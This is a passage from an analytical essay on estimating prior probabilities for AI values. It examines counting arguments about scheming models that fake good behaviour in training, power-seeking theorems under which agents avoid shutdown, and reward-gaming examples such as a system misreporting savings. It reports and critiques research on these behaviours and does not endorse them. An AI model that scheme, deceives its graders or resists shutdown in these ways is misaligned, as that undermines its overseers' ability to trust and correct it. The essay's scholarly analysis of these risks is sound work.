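for some positive number *q*. Choosing the end of the chord at random on the circumference doesn't fit this pattern, which rules out that route to 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius corresponds to *q* = 1, and choosing a random midpoint inside the circle corresponds to *q* = 2. Finally, the answer should stay the same if the circle moves slightly, and only *q* = 1 allows this. Setting *r* to half of *R* then gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chords from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

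Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes's choice to use straws already determined his answer. Jaynes imagined a long straw lying across two overlapping circles, and worked out how moving the circle would affect chords made that way. For other ways of picking chords, the same three symmetries lead to different equations, from which Drory also derives 1/3 and 1/4. In his view, symmetries are useful once the selection procedure is specified, but they can't replace that information. Jaynes admitted that he didn't see how to apply his method to some problems, such as finding how likely a mixture is to be at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine.

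The example of the ten concerns shows how this limits the method for AI values. If the officials know nothing that distinguishes honesty from fairness, swapping the two shouldn't affect their answer. Giving equal weight to all 1,024 combinations passes this test, but so does giving equal weight to each number of concerns from zero to ten. Both also pass if "has" and "lacks" are swapped for all ten concerns at once. To get 1/1,024 rather than 1/11, the officials must also insist that swapping "has" and "lacks" for a single concern, with the other nine unchanged, makes no difference. They would then be assuming that nine concerns give no information about the tenth. The symmetries help the officials identify this assumption but don't help them decide whether to make it.

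### Favouring simple values

Another approach gives up equal probabilities and favours possibilities with short descriptions. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability, so a hypothesis that takes *L* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. This makes it possible to learn from experience, since "all ravens are black" is much shorter than a list of 1,000 individual colours. It also seems to give human values a lower probability than a goal like making paperclips, which sounds simple, because a full account of what people care about would be very long.

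The length of a description depends on the language, however. Mathematicians have proved that the choice of programming language makes only a limited difference. In the example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), if *C*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, then

$$|C_{\text{LISP}}(x) - C_{\text{Python}}(x)| \le b,$$

where *b* is the same for every *x*. But *b* could be large, and a difference of only 100 bits multiplies or divides a probability by 2¹⁰⁰. As *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains, one can also make any chosen string short by taking an existing language and adding a brief command that prints it. A language with a one-word command for human values would make them the simplest goal of all.

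The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes this defence after pointing out that, in a sufficiently odd language, a sequence that switches from zeros to ones can be simpler than one made only of zeros. Someone using that language will make strange predictions at first and sensible ones eventually. This may be good enough for a scientist with many observations, but a default assumption is held before any arrive. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that with little data, a suitable choice of language can justify any prediction, and suggests putting everything one already knows in front of the data. This is good advice, but for AI values it would include what people know about training, and the prior would then have little effect on the resulting probabilities.

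The problem is worse for an agent that has to act on its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a simplicity prior to choose its actions, and shows that a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences. Even if we require the language to be natural, perhaps in the sense that it is easy to translate into some reference language, somebody still has to choose the reference language.

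Modern AI models already represent human values to some extent, so it matters a great deal whether a simplicity prior measures how long a goal takes to describe from scratch or in terms of concepts the model has learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the goal of making paperclips from scratch takes 1,000 bits and describing human values takes a million. The prior then favours paperclips by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰. But if a model has learned about a million concepts from human writing, including both goals, about 20 bits are enough to point to either one, and the two goals are equally simple. These short descriptions work only for a model that has already learned the concepts.

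Pointers remove the penalty on human values but give them no advantage over other targets. A twenty-bit pointer could just as easily pick out whatever pleases the people who grade the model's answers, or the welfare of elephants. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* lists several things that developers might want to point to, including human values, the process of moral philosophy people use to try to work out their values, and a disposition to accept correction. It also raises the concern that people may be too confused for "human values" to refer to anything definite. If all million pointers are equally long, the simplicity prior gives each the same probability. The officials are then back to the principle of indifference, now applied to a list of concepts, and they still need to know how training selects among them.

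### Using a range instead of a single number

The officials could also keep a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. If they accept all three ways of dividing up the possibilities, and count eight concerns out of ten as resemblance, their probabilities run from 5.5% to 67%. This range shows how little they know. A single 50% would not, because someone about to toss a fair coin also says 50%, but knows much more about the coin than the officials know about the purchasing system.

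Someone who starts with such a range can still reach a firm conclusion, because evidence can narrow it. The clean test record from the earlier example, which tripled the odds of human-like values, would move the ends of the range to about 15% and 86%. Adding the mechanistic finding would narrow the range to between 99.4% and 99.98%.

They still have to decide which probabilities belong in the set. If they add the list of a hundred concerns, the bottom of the range falls below one in a billion. If they avoid the choice by including every probability strictly between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence will narrow the range, because any final probability in that range can be reached from an extreme enough starting probability. Huemer argues on similar grounds that if starting probabilities were completely indeterminate, no amount of data would make a conclusion likely. He accepts that evidence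 can usually narrow a range that leaves out the extremes. A set of probabilities is therefore a good way to express limited disagreement about where to start, but it doesn't help with total ignorance. It also doesn't settle how the ministry should act when different probabilities in the set support different decisions.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends separating the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. Suppose someone has seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. They know of one star, so their degree of "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are known to be blank, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Asked for a probability, they might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three sides they haven't seen.

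Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this to experts who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. One expert may have strong evidence on both sides, with a weight of 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. Another may have weights of 0.001 and 0.003, with the remaining 0.996 representing ignorance. Both say 25% because the ratio is the same, but a policymaker should want to know which kind of expert is speaking. Lohn warns against always reading belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, which can fail when analysts combine conflicting opinions. For an AI about which the officials have no evidence, belief in human-like values is 0 and plausibility is 1. These values describe the officials' position accurately but give them no basis for a decision.

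### Possible minds and possible legs

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against confident predictions about AI goals. It compares a list of possible goals to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and friendly goals may likewise look rarer or more common depending on how someone reduces complicated minds to a list. The author is sceptical of both optimists and pessimists who claim to know what future AIs will want.

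A commenter asked whether this meant giving even odds to an AI that spends its time building anime cat-girls. The author said no, and suggested that reasoning about superintelligence without any evidence might not make sense. The commenter then proposed a bet in a world where the outcome wouldn't otherwise affect the bettor, who would win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI didn't kill everyone and lose one cent if it did. Refusing would be absurd, and the commenter argued that anyone who accepts must have a probability in mind.

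Accepting the bet shows less than that. If *p* is the probability that the AI doesn't kill everyone, the bet breaks even when

$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = (1-p) \times 0.01,$$

which makes *p* about one in a hundred billion. Someone whose probabilities ran from 5.5% to 67% would accept it without having settled on any number in between. The post's author replied along these lines, and expected to turn down bets near even odds but to become more willing as the odds moved further away.

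The commenter's main objection was that Bertrand's paradox only moves the problem up a level. There may be many ways to describe the space of possible minds, but under almost all of them, friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space unless someone builds in a lot of very specific information. The commenter imagined an enormous neural network and every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly.

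The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or something similar. Yet a selection process can produce legs fairly easily. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* likewise compares counting arguments about AI with those of creationists, who calculate that almost no possible proteins would work and conclude that living things can't have arisen without a designer.

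The objection shows that friendly goals need an explanation. Anyone who expects an AI to have them should be able to say where the specific information would come from, and "it either has them or it doesn't" doesn't explain that. But the objection doesn't show that an AI will probably be unfriendly, because nobody builds an AI by picking the numbers at random.

The example of legs shows that something can be extremely rare among the possibilities and still be a normal result of the process that actually operates, but it doesn't show that friendliness is such a result. We know that evolution produces legs because we have seen many animals with them, and legs are useful to those animals. Nobody has seen a series of superintelligences, and it is unclear whether training would favour real friendliness over something that looks the same to the people grading it. The post's claim is only that we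 don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

The commenter agreed that the details of training matter most. Using made-up numbers, the commenter gave a random superintelligent network one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly, then raised this to about 20% for one that starts from pretraining and perhaps 50% after post-training. Picking out a target that small takes about 33,000 bits of information, or four kilobytes, roughly a page or two of plain text. Training sets are vastly larger, so training could overcome even such an extreme starting figure if it conveyed the right four kilobytes. How likely it is to do so can't be inferred from the size of the space of possible networks.

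By the end, the author also accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, whereas Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that they provide none for AI doom.

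## Testing arguments that count possible goals

A capable model may do well in training because it wants what the training rewarded, or it may want something else and do well in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls the second kind of model a schemer. He puts the probability of getting a schemer at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard pretraining and post-training, and that the model has coherent goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a person. Much of that estimate rests on a counting argument.

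### Counting the goals that fit the training

Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith lists several kinds of model that would score well, including one that wants gold coins, one that wants something that almost always comes with them, and one that wants the reward itself. Each of these needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have nearly any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as doing well in training is a good way to get the power to pursue it. So among the models that score well, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It doesn't imply that the alternatives are safe, since a model that wants only the reward isn't a schemer but isn't aligned either.

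Carlsmith grants that training eliminates almost all possible models, and he counts only the ones that remain. This is more careful than arguing that an AI's goals will be bad because most possible goals are bad. By that reasoning, nobody could build a car, because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

Getting from numbers to probabilities still takes an assumption. Let *n* be the number of possible models of a given kind that score well, and *w* the average probability that training produces any particular one of them. For schemers (*S*) and non-schemers (*N*),

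$$\frac{P(S)}{P(N)} = \frac{n_S}{n_N} \times \frac{w_S}{w_N}.$$

The strict argument gives the first fraction and assumes that the second is 1. Carlsmith isn't convinced that this is a good approximation, because differences between the kinds of model could affect which kind training produces. For example, a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how its current task serves its later plans, which may reduce its performance.

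Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber other goals, the imbalance might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can halve the number of goals still in contention, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. However, this works only if the steps select against schemer goals.

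Not knowing what training favours isn't enough to support the strict argument, because someone who doesn't know could treat either individual models or whole kinds of model as equally likely. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. In a simplified version of his example, Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picks a restaurant at random, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%. If he chooses a cuisine first, and nobody knows which he prefers, the probability is 50%. Someone who finds the two accounts equally likely should put the probability at about 70%.

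Carlsmith's own reasoning is closer to that last answer. His hazy counting argument is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't produce one. The count still has some influence. Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one very particular goal. But beyond a certain point, a bigger count makes almost no difference. With a thousand Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the mixed answer about Bob rises only from 70% to 75%, and no number of restaurants would raise it further. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, but says it is the one that actually persuades him.

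### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to succeed on new examples, but it can do almost anything on them if it overfits. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so training should produce one that overfits. Many researchers once expected this of networks with more parameters than training examples.

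Belrose and Pope take some numbers from Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The training set had 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ functions answer all of them correctly. That number has about 430 million digits, only about 4,300 fewer than the number of all possible functions. The share of these remaining functions that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for the standard software Belrose and Pope tried to calculate. A rough calculation with the binomial formula puts it at one in 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems generalise to new ones.

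The counting argument also wrongly implies that larger networks should overfit more, because they can compute more functions, most of them useless on new examples. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when engineers adjust the starting values and the learning rate to suit the width.

Ordinary networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training data but did about as well as guessing on new data. In one comparison, they got less than 53% of the new examples right, where guessing would get 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. Their parameters were often close to those of the normally trained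 network, so ordinary training didn't end up at a bad solution even though there were many nearby.

Belrose and Pope blame the failure of counting arguments on the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether because the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They think the hazy argument fails in the same way. A network can also overfit in many ways, but anyone who gave overfitting substantial probability for that reason would have been wrong.

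Carlsmith answered that being wrong in this way needn't be unreasonable. Suppose Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have suggested that he spent his free time at the cinema, but he played golf. Carlsmith doesn't think this should much change anyone's guess about the restaurant. Likewise, overfitting deserved a substantial probability before anybody had seen how networks behave, and learning that it seldom happens doesn't show that schemers deserve a tiny one. He also objected that Belrose and Pope offer no replacement for indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems right to give each resident a low probability of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die.

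This is a fair defence of the hazy argument, but it doesn't help the strict one. Taking the count of functions literally gives a one in 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of success on new addition problems. Success is in fact routine, so the method that produced the estimate is wrong.

What we can infer about goals from the failure depends on why networks generalise. If training favours some property that generalising networks have and schemers lack, the failure is evidence against schemers. Carlsmith said he would gladly focus less on counting if someone identified such a property, but he hadn't yet heard a good candidate. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously like a network that adds correctly in 992 cases and outputs nonsense in the rest. Simplicity is the usual explanation for generalisation, and some people think schemers could have simpler goals than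 other models.

A reader of the essay objected that networks generalise today because engineers worked out how to make them do so. Early attempts presumably went wrong in many ways, including overfitting, until people found techniques to prevent it, and the reader argued that nobody has yet had to find the corresponding techniques for schemers. The objection is partly right, since the results on wide networks, for instance, depend on a careful choice of settings. The more important difference is that scheming would be harder to detect. Engineers can detect overfitting by testing the network on examples held back from training. A model that is only pretending to have good motives would pass such a test, so engineers would have much less to guide them towards a fix.

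### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count functions or parameter settings. The addition example counts functions, but training adjusts parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. Imagine a toy network with three on-off parameters that outputs 1 for every input if all three are on and 0 for every input otherwise. It can compute only two functions, so counting functions gives each a probability of 1/2. Counting the eight parameter settings instead gives the function that always outputs 1 a probability of 1/8 and the function that always outputs 0 a probability of 7/8.

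Evan Hubinger, whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith cites, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. He said he had always meant to count parameter settings or to weight possibilities by their simplicity. The two methods are nearly equivalent. Suppose a network has 1,000 on-off parameters, and one function requires particular values for 50 of them and another for 400. The other parameters can take any value, so 2⁹⁵⁰ settings produce the simpler function and 2⁶⁰⁰ produce the more complicated one. The rule for addition is far simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so this kind of count predicts that networks will generalise and avoids the objection from overfitting.

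It is harder to say whether the counting argument still predicts bad goals. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader argued that under every reasonable weighting, unintended goals that do well in training still greatly outnumber the intended ones. Another replied that this reasoning would also rule out successful image classifiers, and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. The second reader gave the example of a game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although a vast number of bizarre rules would have fitted the new levels equally well.

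The example is good evidence that training doesn't select at random among rules that fit the data. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because the agent in the game knew nothing about its own training. A model that understands its training could score well with almost any long-term goal, so adding a few examples wouldn't distinguish between the goals as well as moving the coin did.

Alexander Turner, who has proved theorems about what most goals lead to, is more critical of counting arguments. He thinks a valid one would have to estimate what share of a network's possible parameter settings produce schemers, given the network's design, and nobody understands networks well enough to do that. In his view, existing counting arguments give roughly no evidence that pretraining and light post-training will produce a schemer. He doesn't claim that alignment is easy, and he explicitly excludes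 systems that developers train to act autonomously. If the ministry's purchasing system was trained that way, his criticism of counting arguments would still apply, but he offers no reassurance about such systems.

### Whether there are inner goals to count

Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are the wrong thing to count. They note that Huemer's repair of the principle of indifference, which applies it only to the facts that explain the others, might justify counting goals if an AI's goals explained its behaviour. That would make sense if a model had a general engine for achieving things and a separate slot that held its goal. They reject this view, which they call goal realism. On their view, goal reductionism, a model learns a large collection of habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a label people apply to some of the resulting patterns. They add that a separate goal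 slot would be inefficient, because the engine would have to store information useful for every goal it might receive.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a planning system for a hospital. A language model proposes a number of plans for an operation, and a classifier trained on past cases scores each plan by how likely it estimates a malpractice suit to be. The system picks the plan with the lowest score. The score influences what the system does, but lowering it isn't the system's goal, even though one might say that the system has an inner goal of avoiding lawsuits. If the system searched through more and more plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to pick ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever. They wouldn't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery.

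Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain a good deal of human behaviour. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they have the explicit aim of going there and can see that the flight would achieve it. If a model plans in the same way, its goals are real enough for the argument. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis about a model with goals only in a looser sense. Belrose and Pope's side then partly conceded, saying that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will have goals, and that their attack on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

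The ministry's problem remains even if goals are just patterns of behaviour, as reductionism holds. Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. The AI that wants diamonds and the one that secretly wants digits of pi therefore differ in their behaviour, but perhaps only in situations that nobody has tested. The officials still need to know how the behaviour they have seen extends to cases they haven't. The success of ordinary generalisation is encouraging, though most of the evidence comes from new cases that resemble the old ones.

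Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for schemers doesn't make them that improbable, so Belrose and Pope also need evidence that training works against schemers. They briefly give two reasons to think it does. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. Networks also behave like collections of shallower networks, which would be poorly suited to long chains of reasoning. The second reason is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, since it can build on the steps it has already written.

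This exchange shows that the strict counting argument fails, along with any large estimate derived from it. The weaker claim that holds is that good performance in training is compatible with many goals besides the intended one, so performance alone can't rule them out. Anyone confident that a model has the intended goal therefore needs a reason why training would favour it. Without further evidence, this makes 0.1% look too low, but it doesn't support 25% or any other particular figure.

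### Goals drawn at random

Another type of counting argument is about means instead of final goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that an AI will probably pursue certain means, such as staying in existence or acquiring resources, whatever its final goals are. If this is right, people can predict some of what an AI will do even if they know nothing about its values.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves around a world with a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward. They keep the world fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are best under most reward assignments.

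A small example shows how this works. An agent has two possible actions. The first leads to a single final outcome, A, in which someone has switched the agent off. The second keeps it running and lets it choose among three final outcomes, B, C and D. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties practically never happen. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and the second action leads to three of them, so it is best with probability

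$$P(\text{second action is best}) = \frac{3}{4}.$$

If the second action led to 999 outcomes, the probability would be 99.9%. Being switched off is only one outcome among many and probably isn't the agent's favourite, so the agent can have reason to avoid it without valuing survival for its own sake. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to one unchanging final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring. The result also depends on how much the agent cares about later states. If it cared only about the next state, each action would give it one draw, and the probabilities would be equal.

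The figure of 3/4 depends on how one draws the rewards. Suppose the reward for A is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, perhaps because the designers tried to make the agent content to be switched off, while the other rewards still lie between 0 and 1. Half of the time, A's reward is above 1 and beats all the others. The rest of the time, all four rewards follow the same distribution, and A wins a quarter of the time. The first action is now best with probability

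$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{5}{8},$$

so the tendency has reversed. If the designers always succeeded in giving A the highest reward, the first action would be best every time.

The result also depends on the outcomes' rewards being independent. If B, C and D are so alike that they always get the same reward, the second action is best only half the time, even though it can still lead to three outcomes. Anyone counting outcomes therefore has to decide how finely to divide them, as the officials did with their list of human concerns.

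Turner and colleagues know that the distribution matters, and their main theorems don't assume independent draws. Instead, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging it. In the small example, four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in six of these and to B, C or D in the other 18, so three arrangements favour staying on for every one that favours being switched off. This is the sense in which they use "most", and the ratio is the same for any four different rewards.

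But the theorem still counts every rearrangement of the reward equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that this may be difficult. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding these tendencies takes a specific choice of reward, much as building a car takes a specific arrangement of parts, but it doesn't show how often designers will succeed.

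*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result from optimal agents to many decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another. This answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but it doesn't show which targets are likely. Turner later came to think that he had misdirected thousands of hours of work on these theorems because he had pictured trained AIs as agents that try to maximise reward. He argues that in the most useful modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network. A network trained this way can end up not pursuing reward at all.

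### What random desires make likely

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much one can predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. He models the agent as maximising expected utility, with utilities drawn at random under very weak conditions. The draw treats all outcomes alike, excludes no assignment of utilities and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

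If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. The agent may not, because the extra lotteries may be useless for its particular goals. But if the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, the agent will almost certainly choose that situation, even if getting there carries a small risk of something bad.

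With some idealisation, these results cover several of the usual examples. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which has much the same effect as being dead, so survival adds possibilities without removing any. Free information is similar, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. The case for money and computing power is weaker, since it assumes that they help with every goal.

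By Tarsney's account, Gallow's 2024 paper "Instrumental Divergence" accepts that some means are useful for most goals but doesn't include the pursuit of power among them. Gallow also warns that the thesis can be made true by definition, since power is bound to be useful if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively without sacrificing anything. Tarsney replies that his own results aren't quite that trivial, because they imply that a random agent may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. But he concedes that they apply exactly in very few real situations, because almost every choice closes off some possibilities as it opens others.

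Once there are trade-offs, having more options doesn't always make a choice more attractive. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first action gives outcome X a probability of 1/2, Y 1/3 and Z 1/6. The second action lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives X 1/3, Y 1/2 and Z 1/6, and the other gives X 1/6, Y 2/3 and Z 1/6. An agent that prefers X to Y will take the first action, and one that prefers Y to X will take the second. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either, even though the second action seems to offer more power by leaving the agent a choice. Adding the second lottery helps only agents that prefer Y to X, and they would have taken the second action without it.

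Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, the first lets the agent eliminate one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. Consider an agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome, and another that cares only about getting one wonderful outcome. Scoring good outcomes as 1 and bad ones as 0, their expected utilities are:

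| | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with all but one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the worst case, and the demanding one wants a better chance of the best case. Treating all outcomes alike doesn't show which type is more common, so we need to know something about the process that produced a random agent's goals to tell which kind of control it is likely to choose.

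The difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about AIs with a good chance of achieving such power than about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and seeking it is risky. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have randomly drawn goals, and he accepts that they may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power or safe to trust with it.

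### From useful to pursued

An agent may find power useful without pursuing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue a little power, such as a monthly salary, but very few want to control the world, and most would find it unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorem shows this.

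The theorem does leave that gap, because it concerns whether keeping options open is best, not how far an agent would go or whom it would harm. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower others. Tarsney likewise notes that agents needn't compete for power. If several friends are ordering a pizza and would all give way to whoever spoke up, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He expects agents to compete for power, at least to some extent, when they want different things and won't give way.

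The bank example assumes human motives, as does the comparison with a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's motives, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. The two possibilities would then roughly cancel, and agents might still be more likely on balance to choose the options that give them more power. Thorstad's objection is much stronger if there is some positive reason to expect agents to have scruples.

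Thorstad argues that a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but won't overthrow anyone to promote it. The argument works only if AIs care far too little about disempowering people, or care about something else so much that it outweighs everything. Thorstad accepts that training can instil the wrong goal. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer and milder as systems learn from a wider range of material, and that no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence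 that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence about what goals a more capable system would have.

Instrumental convergence also does little to distinguish human-like values from alien ones. Suppose the ministry's purchasing system asks for permission to sign larger contracts. A system that wanted paperclips might well ask for this, but so might an honest official who wanted to avoid waiting for signatures. If the request is about equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule it should barely change how probable the officials think it is that the system's values are human-like. Secretly arranging to get the permission would be stronger evidence, since an honest official would be much less likely to do that.

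## Using what is known about how an AI was made

The ministry's officials can't see inside the purchasing system, but they can ask the developer how it was made. The answers can help them estimate how likely training is to produce one kind of AI rather than another, which the counting arguments leave open.

Training data give a model its concepts and many of its habits. A system trained on millions of contracts, complaints and court reports will have learned human ideas of fair dealing and human ways of cheating. The reward strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. If the developer scored the system on the savings it reported, training would encourage hard bargaining, and also misleading bookkeeping if the scoring couldn't detect it. The designers' aims matter because engineers test a model and retrain it to change what they dislike, though they can correct only what they notice. Customers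 then choose among the finished products, and developers keep the versions that sell, which favours honest systems if buyers can recognise dishonesty and flattering ones if they can't.

These influences may conflict, and nobody has a formula for combining them. People making predictions therefore tend to look for a reference class, a set of known cases that the new one seems to resemble.

### Children and companies

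Most children end up with values their parents would recognise, even if they reject their parents' religion or politics. This is partly because children have human brains, so they enjoy company, mind disapproval and usually dislike seeing others in pain. Parents build on these drives but don't have to create them. People who feel relaxed about AI often think of it as humanity's child, which implies that it will differ from us about as much as one generation differs from the next. The comparison works only if training gives an AI something equivalent to these drives, or if upbringing can produce similar values without them.

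Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own odd kind of profit, rather than artificial children making their own odd kind of art. A corporation consists of people, most of them decent, but it doesn't simply pursue the average of what they want, because firms that lose money go out of business and managers who miss their targets lose their jobs.

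This comparison holds only if selection for a measurable result is strong enough to override the values of whatever the thing is made from. That could be true of the purchasing system, which was made from human writing and selected for reported savings. The answer depends on how much training of each kind the developer did, which the officials can find out. A company's worst plans meet some resistance from inside, because employees can object, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI's plans would meet no similar resistance unless the AI had absorbed such scruples from the human writing.

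Christiano doesn't think either comparison is remotely accurate, but together they show that the choice of reference class can make the default comforting or worrying, much as the officials' choice of lists changed their probabilities. It helps to ask what caused the outcomes in the known cases and whether the same cause is present in the AI.

### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a comparison with human evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it did not give people a desire to leave as many copies as possible. People wanted sweet food, sex and company, which tended to lead to surviving children in the conditions where humans evolved. Once they had the technology, they invented ice cream and birth control.

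Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar to happen with AI. Developers may train an AI to do something different from what they think they are asking for. The AI may then develop motives that differ from what it was trained to do, and it may satisfy those motives in new ways once it has more power. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

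The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Being unable to predict next month's weather is no reason to think rain is vanishingly unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that caring about people in the right way is a very small target. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the help from human data to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which makes them astronomically more likely to succeed, though they will still fail.

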